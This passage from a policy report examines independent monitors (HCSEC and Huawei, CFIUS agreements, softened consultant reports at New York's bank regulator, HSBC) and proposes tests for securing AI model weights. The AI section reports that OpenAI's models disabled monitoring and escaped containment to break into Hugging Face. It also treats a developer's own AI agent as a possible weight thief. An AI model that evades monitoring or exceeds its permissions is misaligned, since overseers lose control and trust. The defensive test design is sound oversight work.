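HCSEC's staff found hundreds of flaws in the products of Huawei, the company that paid them, whereas a captured centre would be expected to be lenient. Huawei's own executives sat on the board that published the results, and every member agreed to the text. In the model of concealment described earlier, R was small and L was large. The staff had skills that were scarce in Britain and clearances that GCHQ sponsored, so they did not depend on Huawei for a career. The company also gained something from a credible centre, because the centre's work was a condition of Huawei's acceptance in Britain.

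The board's more critical verdicts coincided with American pressure on allies to exclude Huawei, so politics may have affected their tone. But the board based them on detailed counts that Huawei could check, and Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering. NCSC also said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Its statement was not evidence that Huawei's software had no back doors, since for most products HCSEC could not show that it had read the code running in the network. Careless code also helps intruders, even if the programmer meant no harm.

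Huawei was much slower to change how it worked. NCSC's predecessor had demanded proper control over software versions in 2010. In 2016, HCSEC reported on the continuing problems, and Huawei rejected the report. In September 2018, the board asked for a repair plan for just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei mostly described its existing procedures and, given another four weeks, made no real progress. It then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, but the board had not seen a detailed plan for the money. The board noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no visible improvement.

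The board had no power to fine Huawei or to control what British operators bought. One operator had installed a Huawei system for handling text messages despite problems in HCSEC's evaluation. Huawei sold equipment in 140 countries, so rebuilding its whole engineering process to satisfy one country would have been expensive. Huawei was more willing to fix particular products when NCSC insisted. This is why the 2020 results showed good progress on the old circuit boards but no overall improvement in the software.

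NCSC called the discovery of so many problems a sign that the system was working properly. That is partly true, because operators used the findings to protect their networks. HCSEC also had a duty to help Huawei improve its engineering, which made it partly an adviser, like Howard at ZTE. Neither role gave it the power to make Huawei fix the problems. The government needed to decide in advance what it would do if Huawei failed to fix them, such as banning new installations after a fixed date.

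### What happened after the ban

Operators eventually had to stop buying from Huawei, but HCSEC's findings were not the stated reason. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and later added its British subsidiary, which included HCSEC. The centre had trouble obtaining some testing tools, and it had to learn to examine new hardware as Huawei replaced American parts. After the United States tightened the restrictions in May 2020, NCSC concluded that it could no longer guarantee the security of future Huawei 5G equipment. Computer Weekly's *Huawei technology banned from UK national comms infrastructure* reported that operators would have to stop buying the equipment and remove what they had from 5G networks by 2027.

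HCSEC still had work to do because Huawei equipment remained in British networks. In November 2020 Huawei and NCSC moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List but which Huawei still owned indirectly. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* describes further difficulties. Huawei's letter giving HCSEC's director authority over money, hiring and purchasing expired on 20 December, and its replacement arrived late. A contractual matter, which the board linked to uncertainty over a new telecoms security law, also limited NCSC's choice of products for the centre to test. Hardware arrived late for six of the year's nine requests, though the pandemic may explain some of the delays.

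The 2021 report appears to be the last one made public. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cited a claim in the Telegraph that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve the next one. In June 2024, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government said it had replaced the board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements". Outsiders cannot judge whether the new arrangements are stronger, but these lack the board's most valuable feature, which was that operators and members of Parliament could read the evidence.

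A mandate can prevent some interruptions to testing. It should place the testing team in a separate legal entity from the beginning, with its own money and written authority that does not lapse, so that sanctions on the company or a delay at its headquarters cannot stop the tests. The team should also keep testing a product while the company withdraws it, because old equipment can be most vulnerable when nobody expects to sell more of it.

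### Monitors in foreign-investment agreements

The United States uses private security monitors in many companies with foreign owners. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies chaired by the Treasury, can ask the president to block a foreign purchase of an American business. It can also let the purchase go ahead under a national security agreement, which may restrict who sees certain data, require American citizens in key positions, or keep foreign owners away from sensitive technology. The committee supervises more than 200 agreements and conditions, and an outside monitor or auditor checks compliance with many of them.

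The company usually proposes the monitor, and the agencies that supervise the agreement, often the Defense and Justice Departments, approve or reject its choice. The company signs the contract and pays the monitor, who reports to the agencies. A 2018 law requires the committee to ensure that the monitor owes no fiduciary duty, or legal duty of loyalty, to the parties to the agreement. Khanna and Dickinson had proposed that powerful monitors in criminal settlements should owe such a duty. Under the law, the company can still influence the monitor because it usually proposes the candidate and pays for the work.

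The committee did not fine a company for breaking an agreement until 2018, when it charged an unnamed company $1 million for failures that included missing security policies and inadequate reports. In 2019 it fined another company $750,000 for failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data. In August 2024 the Treasury disclosed a $60 million fine against T-Mobile, whose German owner had accepted a security agreement when T-Mobile merged with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data in 2020 and 2021, and had not reported some incidents promptly. The fine was the committee's largest, and equalled less than three days of T-Mobile's 2023 profit.

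In another case from 2024, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors. This left the post of security director vacant and the company's government security committee unable to function, so neither could check compliance. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States fined the company $8.5 million. An agreement can guard against this by delaying any removal until the government has approved a replacement.

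In its short notices, the Treasury does not credit a monitor with discovering any of these breaches. Monitors may well have contributed, but their reports are secret, so there is far less evidence about them than about HCSEC. In a February 2025 policy, the Trump administration also called for specific actions that companies can complete by a deadline, instead of open-ended compliance duties. A deadline works for selling a subsidiary or moving a database, but a company has to protect secret technology for as long as it holds it.

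TikTok's proposal to the committee, drafted in 2022, would have improved on HCSEC's methods in two ways. The American company Oracle would have inspected the app's source code, built the app itself and delivered it to the app stores, so it would have known that the delivered app matched the reviewed code without having to reconstruct builds afterwards, as in Huawei's case. The plan also gave outsiders a direct role in operating the system. But the amount of code posed a new danger. The Justice Department argued in court in 2024 that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle would need three years to review.

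Oracle's role as monitor risked a conflict of interest because TikTok also paid it for cloud computing. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, Oracle owns 15% of the new American TikTok company and also checks its compliance with the security terms. As a part owner, Oracle has a strong interest in preventing a scandal, but also an interest in keeping one hidden.

### A test plan for AI model weights

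A developer cannot recall stolen weights, so a monitor has to test whether a theft would succeed rather than wait for evidence of one. The mandate should name the attacker that the company must be able to stop. Researchers at RAND distinguish five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. Ordinary good practice can stop amateurs, while stopping the most capable agencies may require equipment that nobody yet sells. If the mandate requires only "appropriate" security, the company and the monitor are likely to disagree about which findings are violations.

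The monitor does not need to read or hold the weights. It can run all the tests below using decoys, records and attempts to gain access, so its staff do not become an extra route for theft.

#### Who can read the weights

The company lists every place where the model's weights exist, including training computers, servers that answer customers, backups, cloud providers and researchers' experimental copies. The monitor searches for copies missing from the list. Weight files are very large, so searching storage records for unusually large files is a good start, although it may miss smaller versions of a model.

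For each location, the monitor queries the system, rather than relying on managers, to list the people and programs that could read the files. The list should include administrators who can give themselves permission, engineers with physical access to the machines, and AI agents that use an employee's account. A useful measure is the number of people who could copy a complete set of weights without anyone else's approval, which should be zero. The monitor then tests the result by asking randomly chosen employees to try to open a decoy file, and by checking whether the accounts of people who left last month still work.

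Developers also need researchers to experiment with their models, and very strict controls would slow that down. Most experiments can run through a program that sends questions to the model and returns its answers or internal measurements without releasing the model file. When a researcher needs the file itself, the company should record why and remove access once the work is finished.

#### How the company logs copies

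The size of the weights makes theft easier to notice. For example, copying one terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Limiting the traffic that leaves the machines holding the weights therefore gives an alarm more time to detect a theft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced such limits. A thief can still copy slowly, use several routes or compress the file, so the alarm should add up traffic over weeks.

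To test whether the company would detect theft of its model weights, the monitor creates a file of random numbers as large as the real weights and tries to send it out, once quickly and once slowly. The monitor records how long someone takes to notice and whether the log shows the whole transfer. The logs should go to a separate system that neither the weights' administrators nor the company's AI agents can alter, since OpenAI has reported cases in which its models disabled monitoring.

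An evaluator may test one version of a model while customers or staff use another, a problem similar to the one HCSEC had with binaries. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, can show whether two copies are the same. But companies often convert weights into a smaller format before using them, which changes the fingerprint. The conversion therefore needs to be repeatable, with a log that links each converted file to the original. Requiring this before the first model arrives is much easier than reconstructing the record later, as Huawei's customers discovered.

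#### How the company vets staff and suppliers

HCSEC's clearances typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they had passed. Three people already employed by HCSEC failed the check in 2017 and one more failed in 2018, but the escort rule limited the damage. An AI developer cannot put thousands of employees through a government clearance, and many of its best researchers are foreign nationals who might not qualify. It should instead give only a small group access to the model weights and reserve the most thorough checks for that group. The monitor samples members of the group and confirms that the company completed each person's checks before giving them access.

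Background checks reveal little about employees whom a foreign government later threatens or bribes. The company therefore also needs a confidential way for employees to report threats or bribe offers without losing their jobs for having received them. The monitor should ask how many reports the company has received and what it did about them. If a large company has received none in several years, employees may not know about the channel or may not trust it.

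The monitor should list the suppliers that run the data centres, maintain the equipment, provide the software or can log in remotely. It should then copy NCSC's exercise in Shanghai. The monitor names a component during a meeting, and engineers show on the live system where the company uses it, who supports it and when support ends. The company should have to replace components before their support ends, because replacing Huawei's circuit boards took years.

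#### Attack exercises

A team of hired attackers can show whether the separate protections work together. The monitor should choose the team and set the dates, telling only the agency and a few named executives. The company's security staff then cannot prepare, but someone can still stop the exercise if it threatens a real service. The attackers try to reach a decoy copy of the weights, stored in the same kind of location as the real one.

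Each year the exercises should cover at least these starting points:

- an outsider with no access, who may send false emails to employees
- an employee with an ordinary account who wants to steal the weights
- an administrator who works alone
- a supplier's technician or a compromised software update
- one of the developer's own AI agents, with its usual tools and permissions

The last case has already happened, when OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face. A failed test attack is weak evidence of safety. Even if a real attacker would succeed one time in four, five test attacks would all fail about 24% of the time. The monitor should therefore report how far each team got, what stopped it and how long the company took to notice. If a team got past three of four barriers without setting off an alarm, the company did badly even if the team didn't steal the weights.

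#### Time to repair

This is where the plan has to improve most on HCSEC, which could measure Huawei's delays but could not end them. The table gives possible deadlines, which the agency should adjust before signing the mandate.

| Finding | Stop the immediate danger | Complete the repair |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider could copy the weights | 24 hours | 14 days |
| One insider could copy them alone | 3 days | 30 days |
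| One protection or log fails, but others still work | 14 days | 90 days |

The monitor measures repair time from when it tells the company about the problem until it has repeated the original test to confirm the repair. It should also check whether the repair has created a new weakness, as Huawei's broadband fix did, and look for the same mistake in other systems. If the mistake keeps returning, the company has to fix the process that produces it and show over several releases that the fix has worked. For each finding, the monitor counts the affected machines still waiting for repair, because the average repair time can look good while the oldest and hardest cases remain unrepaired.

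When a company misses a deadline, the agency needs a response it will use. It could draw money from escrow for each week of delay, then forbid the company to place new weights at the affected site, and finally order it to take the copies already there offline. The agency should be able to grant an extension, with written reasons, if an urgent repair would interrupt a service that hospitals or other essential users rely on.

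## Reporting what the monitor finds

A company that cannot choose, underpay or obstruct its monitor can still try to change the report. Many monitors show the company a draft so that it can point out mistakes, and the government reads only the final version. Between 2012 and 2015, New York's bank regulator investigated three consulting firms and found that each had removed important passages between the draft and the final version.

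### What the mandate has to settle

| Question | Terms that suit the company | Stricter terms | Cost of the stricter terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the report first? | The company | Company and government on the same day, or the government alone if evidence might disappear | The government sees mistakes that the company could have corrected in private |
| May the company see drafts? | Yes, with comments by telephone | Only drafts that the government also receives, with comments in writing | The agency has more to read |
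| What must the monitor report at once? | Nothing | A list of events, within a day | Some false alarms |
| What does the public read? | Nothing | A regular summary that the monitor writes | Competitors and attackers read it too |
| Who decides on deletions? | The company | The monitor, with an appeal to the agency or a retired judge | Disputes delay publication |

The rule on drafts matters most, because a company that can persuade the monitor to drop a passage from a draft doesn't need to delete it later.

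### Three softened reports

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervises the New York branches of many foreign banks. In all three cases, a bank had removed the names of customers in Iran or other sanctioned countries from payment messages so that filters in New York would not stop the money, a practice called wire stripping. A consultant then reviewed the bank's past payments. Deloitte's position was closest to a monitor's, because a 2004 agreement with DFS's predecessor and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York required Standard Chartered to hire a consultant. Regulators also relied on the reports of the other two firms, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and Promontory.

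Deloitte's draft included a recommendation about the use of "cover payments" to evade controls. These are transfers between banks whose messages need not name the customers. Standard Chartered objected, and Deloitte removed the recommendation. In an October 2005 e-mail, a Deloitte partner called the material "too politically sensitive" for both firms and added, "That is why I drafted the watered-down version." Regulators lifted the 2004 agreement in 2007, relying partly on the report. The New York State Department of Financial Services published the e-mail in its August 2012 *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39*, after reviewing more than 30,000 pages of documents for its case against the bank.

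DFS first accused Deloitte of deleting all references to certain types of payment. Deloitte denied this and said it had only dropped a recommendation that was in an earlier draft, according to International Business Times' *Standard Chartered's Consultancy Deloitte Denies Aiding Money Laundering*. The June 2013 settlement came close to Deloitte's version. Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year* quotes Deloitte as saying that DFS found no evidence that it had knowingly helped the bank break the law. Deloitte's consulting unit still paid $10 million and gave up work at DFS-regulated institutions for a year. The settlement also covered a separate breach, in which a senior employee sent Standard Chartered confidential reports about other Deloitte clients.

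The clearest case is that of PwC, which Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired in 2007 to search a year of payments for breaches of US sanctions. On 1 May 2008 regulators asked the bank directly whether it removed names from payment messages, and a very senior official denied it. Three weeks later the bank gave PwC its written instructions for removing them. PwC added a warning to its draft report that it would have used a different approach if it had known about the instructions. On 13 June the bank's compliance managers demanded that PwC remove the warning. PwC replaced it with a statement that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data.

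PwC also dropped its recommendation of a forensic investigation, along with the English translation of the instructions, which referred to "enemy countries". The bank's compliance manager had written that the exact wording "might cause unnecessary concern to the regulators". These details come from the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Defendant Superintendent Maria Vullo's Answer, Defenses, and Counterclaims* (2018), a filing in a later lawsuit between DFS and the bank. The filing presents DFS's side, but the bank had already admitted in 2014 that it misled the regulator.

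The report affected the size of the bank's first penalty. Many of the original payment messages were no longer available, so the bank proposed estimating the total from PwC's findings, and DFS settled for $250 million in June 2013. Shortly afterwards, DFS obtained evidence of the changes to the report. In August 2014 PwC paid $25 million, and its regulatory advisory unit accepted a two-year suspension. DFS released four successive versions of the passage, which show how the warning was removed (Corporate Crime Reporter's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers Unit Fined for Improperly Altering a Report*). That November the bank agreed to pay another $315 million (DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014)).

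Standard Chartered's lawyers hired Promontory in April 2010 to review the bank's payments for sanctioned customers. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) shows that many of the changes to Promontory's reports were small.

| In the draft | In the final report | Who wanted the change |
|---|---|---|
| The review asks whether payment methods "might hide information" from the New York branch or evade screening | The review asks whether Iranian companies' payments "were treated differently" | Not identified |
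| Transactions "that should be called to the attention of authorities" | Transactions that "may be of interest to the authorities" | The bank's in-house lawyer |
| A category called "potential violations" | A longer description of payments "with a US nexus" | The bank's lawyers |
| Names of certain branches and the dollar payments each had sent | Removed | A bank employee |
| A possible timeline for Dubai, where potential violations were rising | Left out, although the timeline for Jersey, where they were falling, stayed in | Promontory's staff, who expected the bank to object |

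The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) opened its investigation in September 2013 and questioned seven current and former Promontory employees under oath about their own e-mails. One former analyst testified that an instruction to make a title "more bland" meant making it more accurate. On 3 August 2015 DFS announced that it would deny Promontory access to confidential supervisory information, which almost all work of this kind requires. Promontory settled 15 days later. Under its agreement with DFS, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, it paid $15 million and agreed to take no new work requiring such information for six months. It admitted only that some of its conduct had not met DFS's "current requirements", and DFS withdrew its broader threat to deny access.

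Export Law Blog, which had long criticised DFS as over-reaching, described the Promontory edits as changes to some words. Some of the edits are defensible. The bank's lawyers argued that "potential violation" was too close to a legal term used by the Treasury's sanctions office, and that Promontory should not make legal judgements. But Promontory had used the phrase in its project plans, and the lawyers had used it in a submission to the same office. Leaving out the Dubai timeline also changed more than wording, because potential violations there had increased more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004.

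The penalties were probably too small to deter a firm that cared only about money. Promontory earned $54.5 million in fees from the review, so the $15 million was little more than a quarter of what it earned. The $15 million was a larger share of its profit, and permanent exclusion from New York banking would have cost far more, but DFS dropped that threat in about two weeks. One of Promontory's analysts wrote during the review that the most important thing was to finish without damaging the relationship with the bank.

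### Drafts to both sides on the same day

None of the three regulators had the key evidence on file. It was in e-mails and drafts that DFS obtained years later. If PwC had sent its drafts to DFS and the bank at the same time, DFS would have read the warning within weeks of hearing the bank's denial. It could have ordered the forensic investigation in 2008, five years before it set the penalty.

The company should see the draft, as long as the government receives the same text at the same time and can compare it with the final version. A total ban on showing drafts to the company would also prevent softening, but companies find real mistakes, such as a security monitor's misunderstanding of how a system works, and they need a chance to point out trade secrets before the public summary appears.

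The monitor must also keep the comments it receives on drafts. Under the 2013 settlement, Deloitte had to list in its final report everyone at the bank who had substantively commented on drafts, and to tell DFS about any material disagreement. It also had to give DFS a record of the recommendations the bank rejected. DFS intended these terms as a model for other consultants. They would have shown who commented on a draft but not necessarily what each person wanted changed. The Promontory settlement partly fixed this by making the firm document every change it made at the suggestion of a client or its lawyers. But this still leaves out requests the firm refused, and a long list of those can show what the company is worried about.

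Some of the most damaging requests were made in conversation. The bank's lawyers asked Promontory to drop "potential violations" during a call, and Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi's managers made their demand to PwC in a meeting. The mandate should therefore require written comments. If the monitor and the company need to discuss a technical point, the agency should be able to join, and the monitor should record what each side said.

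The same rules should apply to the government, and its comments should be recorded in the same log as the company's. An agency that has praised a settlement may also want a milder report, or it may want a harsher one to justify a penalty.

These rules do not catch a monitor who softens the first draft. Promontory's analysts left out the Dubai timeline because they expected "strong pushback", so it would not have appeared in any draft the government saw. In monthly private meetings between consultant and regulator, which Deloitte's terms also included, the agency can ask what the monitor left out. The monitor should enter each finding in a dated register on the day of the test, before anyone considers how it will read. Back-checks can then test the register as well as the report.

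### The HSBC report

In December 2012 HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, after drug traffickers had laundered $881 million through its American bank and the group had broken US sanctions. HSBC accepted a monitor whose reports would stay confidential. John Gleeson, a federal judge in New York, approved the agreement on condition that he could keep track of how the parties carried it out.

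In April 2015 the Justice Department sent Judge Gleeson a six-page summary of the monitor's annual report, which ran to more than 250 pages. The monitor thought that HSBC was acting in good faith but had moved too slowly in some areas, and that senior managers in one part of the bank had not cooperated properly with internal compliance reviews. Gleeson ordered the department to file the whole report, and Hubert Moore, a member of the public who had his own complaint against HSBC, asked to see it. Gleeson (2016), in *United States of America v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.*, ruled that the public had a right to a redacted version.

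HSBC and the Justice Department appealed and won in July 2017. In *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that a trial court has no authority to supervise a deferred prosecution agreement unless someone shows impropriety. Gleeson therefore did not need the report for his work as a judge, and the public's right of access to court documents did not cover it. The court did not decide whether publication would do harm. BuzzFeed News later requested the report under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2024 another appeals court sent that case back to the trial judge to consider what harm disclosure would foreseeably cause.

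A government that wants the public to read a monitor's findings should write publication into the mandate, because a judge may be unable to add it afterwards. Many export settlements never reach a judge, and even a judge's involvement does not guarantee openness, as the sealed ZTE file shows. The monitor should write the summary instead of the prosecutors. Prosecutors did include bad news in their letter on HSBC, but they were also defending their decision not to prosecute the bank.

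### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

HSBC and the Justice Department argued that employees would speak less freely if they expected the public to read what they said. Gleeson decided to remove everything that identified an employee and publish the rest. That works well in a bank with thousands of staff, but less well in a team of five engineers, where colleagues can guess who described a particular fault. For small teams, the monitor should publish its conclusions but not the employee accounts behind them.

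The parties also feared that the report would give criminals a "road map" to the weak points in HSBC's controls. Gleeson had read it and found much of the information too general to help a money launderer, and many of the faults were already past. Security findings are more dangerous to publish, since an attacker can use a precise description of an unrepaired flaw the same day. That justifies delaying publication until the flaw is repaired, but it doesn't justify permanent secrecy. HCSEC's board published counts and descriptions of Huawei's defects for years, and British operators kept the equipment running.

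Publication also gives the company more reason to fight over wording, because a public sentence could move its share price. The monitor should therefore write a full report for only the agency and the company, and a separate summary for publication. The full report can then be blunt, and arguments about wording can concentrate on the summary.

The main argument for disclosing what monitors report is that the government may not act on it. Gleeson asked what would happen if a monitor found that HSBC was still laundering money for drug traffickers and prosecutors took no action. In a milder case at ZTE, the Justice Department declined to pursue three of Stanton's findings. If the public can read that a monitor reported a breach, officials have to explain why they did not pursue it. People can also judge the monitor, who might otherwise collect fees for years without finding anything.

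Scholars have added a third reason, that monitors could learn from each other. Ford and Hess describe a forerunner of corporate monitorships, the trusteeships over corrupt labour unions. The trustees issued no public reports and had little contact with one another, so each had to work out a strategy alone, and the results were uneven. Ford and Hess wanted later monitorships to build on the experience of earlier ones. Root Martinez argued in the Harvard Law Review in 2023 for public reporting of monitorship outcomes.

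There is little evidence for or against publishing monitors' reports. Employees might plausibly say less if reports are published, but HSBC's report never came out in the way Gleeson ordered, so his redactions were never tested. HCSEC's experience suggests that a monitor can publish regularly and still find faults, though its staff worked mainly from code and relied less on what people told them. Since nobody yet knows how much publication reduces candour, a published summary with a confidential full report is a reasonable compromise.

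### What AI evaluators may publish

The same disputes began at AI companies in autumn 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that as recently as 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams.

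Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

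Anthropic's answer leaves new evaluators in a weaker position than PwC or Promontory, whose clients had to persuade them to make changes, because a company with a right of approval can withhold it. OpenAI's answer is better, but if the company alone decides what is confidential, readers have only the evaluator's word that the redactions did not matter. A source told Reuters that information about a model's risks can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property. An existing contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

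When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, it saw unredacted internal material and asked the company to confirm several assumptions on which METR's assessment would depend. METR could not publish the answers, so readers could follow its reasoning but not check those assumptions.

In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to better terms. According to Clubic, METR may publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require deletions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can say publicly that it thinks Anthropic has cut too much, without revealing the content. Evaluators on the middle tier can publish on the same terms, but those on the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent. Anthropic may widen SecureBio's rights after its current review.

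The right to object in public is valuable because abusing the power to delete would hurt Anthropic's reputation. But nobody independent decides who is right, and readers cannot judge a dispute about text they have not seen. The deletions also matter more than in a government monitorship. BIS reads everything ZTE's coordinator writes, including what the public does not see. METR works under a voluntary agreement and does not owe any agency the full text, so a deleted passage may never reach an official.

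METR has used its freedom to publish. It lists two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. Between those dates, it published the results of a three-week test that found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. Evaluators can therefore disclose that a security system has weaknesses, at least when the company agrees.

METR and Redwood Research disclosed that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in response to OpenAI's feedback. OpenAI also redacted non-public information. The evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. Promontory's staff also changed tone and emphasis, but METR and Redwood had no fees from OpenAI to protect, and they told readers what kinds of changes they had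 made. They also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This candour is unusual, but readers still cannot compare the versions. A log of OpenAI's comments would let them see how much the feedback changed the report.

### A specimen schedule

The schedule below is for a government-imposed monitor of compliance with export or security rules. It keeps reports quarterly for the whole term, whereas ZTE's coordinator could switch to six-monthly reports after the first year.

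| Document | Deadline | Recipients | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | 24 hours after the monitor has credible evidence | The agency, and the company at the same time unless evidence or a witness is at risk | Unreported illegal exports, theft or suspected theft of controlled designs or model weights, a flaw that would let an outsider copy them, destruction of records, obstruction, retaliation |
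| Draft quarterly report | 15 working days after the quarter ends | The agency and the company, in a single message | Tests, results, unresolved findings, late or refused answers |
| Final quarterly report | 15 working days after the draft | The agency and the company, in a single message | The corrected text, every comment on the draft and the monitor's replies |
| Public summary | Every six months, within 30 days of the second final report | Everyone | Number and type of tests, findings by seriousness, overdue repairs, limits on access, and what the agency did about earlier findings |
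| Log of deletions | With each public summary | The full log to the agency and the company, and a version without the deleted text to everyone | An entry for each deletion |

If the monitor withholds an immediate notice from the company, the agency should confirm within two working days that the secrecy is necessary and review the decision every two weeks. Otherwise the company might leave a dangerous flaw unfixed because nobody has told it.

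Comments on the draft quarterly report work as follows:

1. The company and the agency each have seven working days to comment in writing. They may point out errors, supply missing evidence or identify secrets.
2. The monitor answers every comment and marks each resulting change in the text. Changes to tone count as changes.
3. The monitor may keep a finding that the company disputes, and attaches the company's response in full.
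4. If either side contacts the monitor about the draft in any other way, the monitor records it.
5. The monitor keeps all versions, and the register of findings, for five years after the term ends.

The company may ask the monitor to delete four kinds of material from the public summary: trade secrets, details of unrepaired flaws, information that identifies an employee or informant, and material that the law forbids the monitor to publish. Embarrassment and the effect on the share price are not grounds for deletion. The monitor decides within five working days, and either side can appeal to the agency. If the agency wants a passage removed, a retired judge with the necessary clearance decides, because the passage may be about the agency's failure to act.

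Each public entry in the log of deletions gives:

- the place and approximate length of the missing passage
- the category, and who asked for the deletion
- who decided, and whether the monitor agreed
- whether the passage supports one of the main conclusions
- the date on which the monitor will restore it, or the next date for reviewing a deletion with no fixed end

If the monitor withholds a passage because it describes an unrepaired flaw, the monitor restores it once a repeat test confirms the repair. If the company misses its repair deadline, the monitor publishes the number of days overdue but still withholds the technical details.

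## Length of service, removal and the end of a monitorship

A monitor's usefulness changes over time, even with honest reporting rules. A new team has to learn the company's products, systems and staff before it can tell an odd transaction from a normal one. If that takes nine months, it uses up more than a third of a two-year term and less than a tenth of a ten-year one. But over a long term, the monitor gets to know the managers and ends up checking systems the company built on the monitor's advice. The monitor's firm also hires staff on the assumption that the fee will continue.

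Ford and Hess found that monitors in American criminal settlements usually serve for 18 to 36 months. The length seems to depend more on the settlement than on any estimate of how long reform will take, since the monitor normally leaves when the company's probation ends. But Siemens accepted a monitor for four years and ZTE for ten. After the crypto exchange Binance pleaded guilty in 2023 to breaking banking rules, the Justice Department imposed one monitor for three years and the Treasury another for five. Trusteeships over corrupt labour unions had terms ranging from 18 months to indefinite.

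### What happens after the monitor leaves

In *Out of Site, Out of Mind?*, Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023) ran what they believe is the first statistical test of whether monitors reduce later violations. They collected 193 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements that the Justice Department signed with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019, and compared the 59 that required a monitor with the 134 that did not. Every company in the study had been in serious trouble and had made promises to prosecutors.

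Gallo and colleagues took violations from Violation Tracker, a database that the nonprofit Good Jobs First compiles from penalties imposed by 47 federal agencies. The companies had 8,820 violations between 2000 and 2019, an average of 46 each. These included every kind of offence, not just repeats of the original one, and more than 60% concerned employment or environmental law. The researchers then compared the change in violations at companies with and without monitors before, during and after the agreements. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any improvement that follows a settlement whether or not there is a monitor.

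While the monitor was on site, monitored companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the comparison group. The two groups had not differed significantly before the agreements, and they did not differ significantly after the monitor left. The researchers concluded that companies had returned to their old level of violations.

The paper's estimate of eight to 12 fewer violations per company applies the percentage reduction to 20 years of violations. At the average rate, a company commits about six violations in the 31 months that a typical monitor stays, so a monitor prevents one or two in that time. The finding about the years after a monitor leaves is also less certain than it sounds. The simplest version of the model gives about 9% fewer violations in those years, with a margin of error from roughly 26% fewer to 12% more, so there may be a modest lasting benefit or none.

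The researchers also tried to measure the companies' ethics and compliance culture. They used software to find words that tend to appear near "ethics" and "compliance", then counted those words in executives' unscripted answers to investors. During the monitorship, this score rose by 24–28% relative to the comparison group. A further test suggested that monitors reduced violations by changing the culture, though the statistical link was weak.

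The study by Gallo and colleagues does not show that the culture reverted after the monitor left, although they concluded that the cultural improvement did not last either. Their estimates for the years after the monitorship are slightly higher than those for the monitorship itself, but too imprecise to be statistically significant. Executives may also mention compliance more often simply because investors ask about the monitor.

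Monitored companies' culture scores stayed higher after longer monitorships and when the monitor had done the job before. Violations did not follow this pattern, and only about 14 of the monitors had previous experience, so this is weak evidence for longer terms.

The researchers checked whether other agencies scrutinised companies less while a monitor was present, and found no drop in environmental inspections. However, the database records penalties, which can come years after the misconduct, so some of the fall in penalties during a monitor's term may reflect earlier behaviour.

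Gallo and colleagues estimate that an average monitorship costs $30 million to $50 million in total, about 2% of a company's net income. After the monitor left, companies applied for fewer patents than the comparison group, though this result is only weakly significant. The researchers suggest that monitored companies had become more cautious, and that this might explain why managers later dropped their commitment to compliance.

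### Which companies get a monitor

Gallo and colleagues found that a company that disclosed its own wrongdoing was about 18 to 22 percentage points less likely to get a monitor. Companies with larger penalties or orders to change their boards were more likely to get one, and companies with more independent directors were less likely. Size and profitability made no clear difference.

Monitored companies were therefore worse behaved to begin with, and may have had more room to improve. To account for this, the researchers matched them with similar companies without monitors, in one test by comparing the wording of the compliance terms in their agreements. The reduction during the monitorship remained at around a quarter in most versions of the analysis. They also calculated that unmeasured differences would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain away the result.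 Still, no database records how sincere managers are, which prosecutors can judge when they meet them.

The study has little direct evidence on export and security rules. Only eight of the 193 agreements concerned export controls, and two of those required a monitor. Export violations made up 1% of the total. A company that hides one serious diversion of advanced chips would hardly affect these figures.

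The results suggest that a monitor's presence deters violations more reliably than it reforms a company. A government should therefore plan checks for after the monitor leaves and not treat a clean final year as proof of lasting change.

### Removing and replacing a monitor

Only the government should be able to dismiss a monitor, but the mandate also has to protect the monitor from the government. An official can remove a strict monitor as a favour to a company or during a trade negotiation.

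| Event | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
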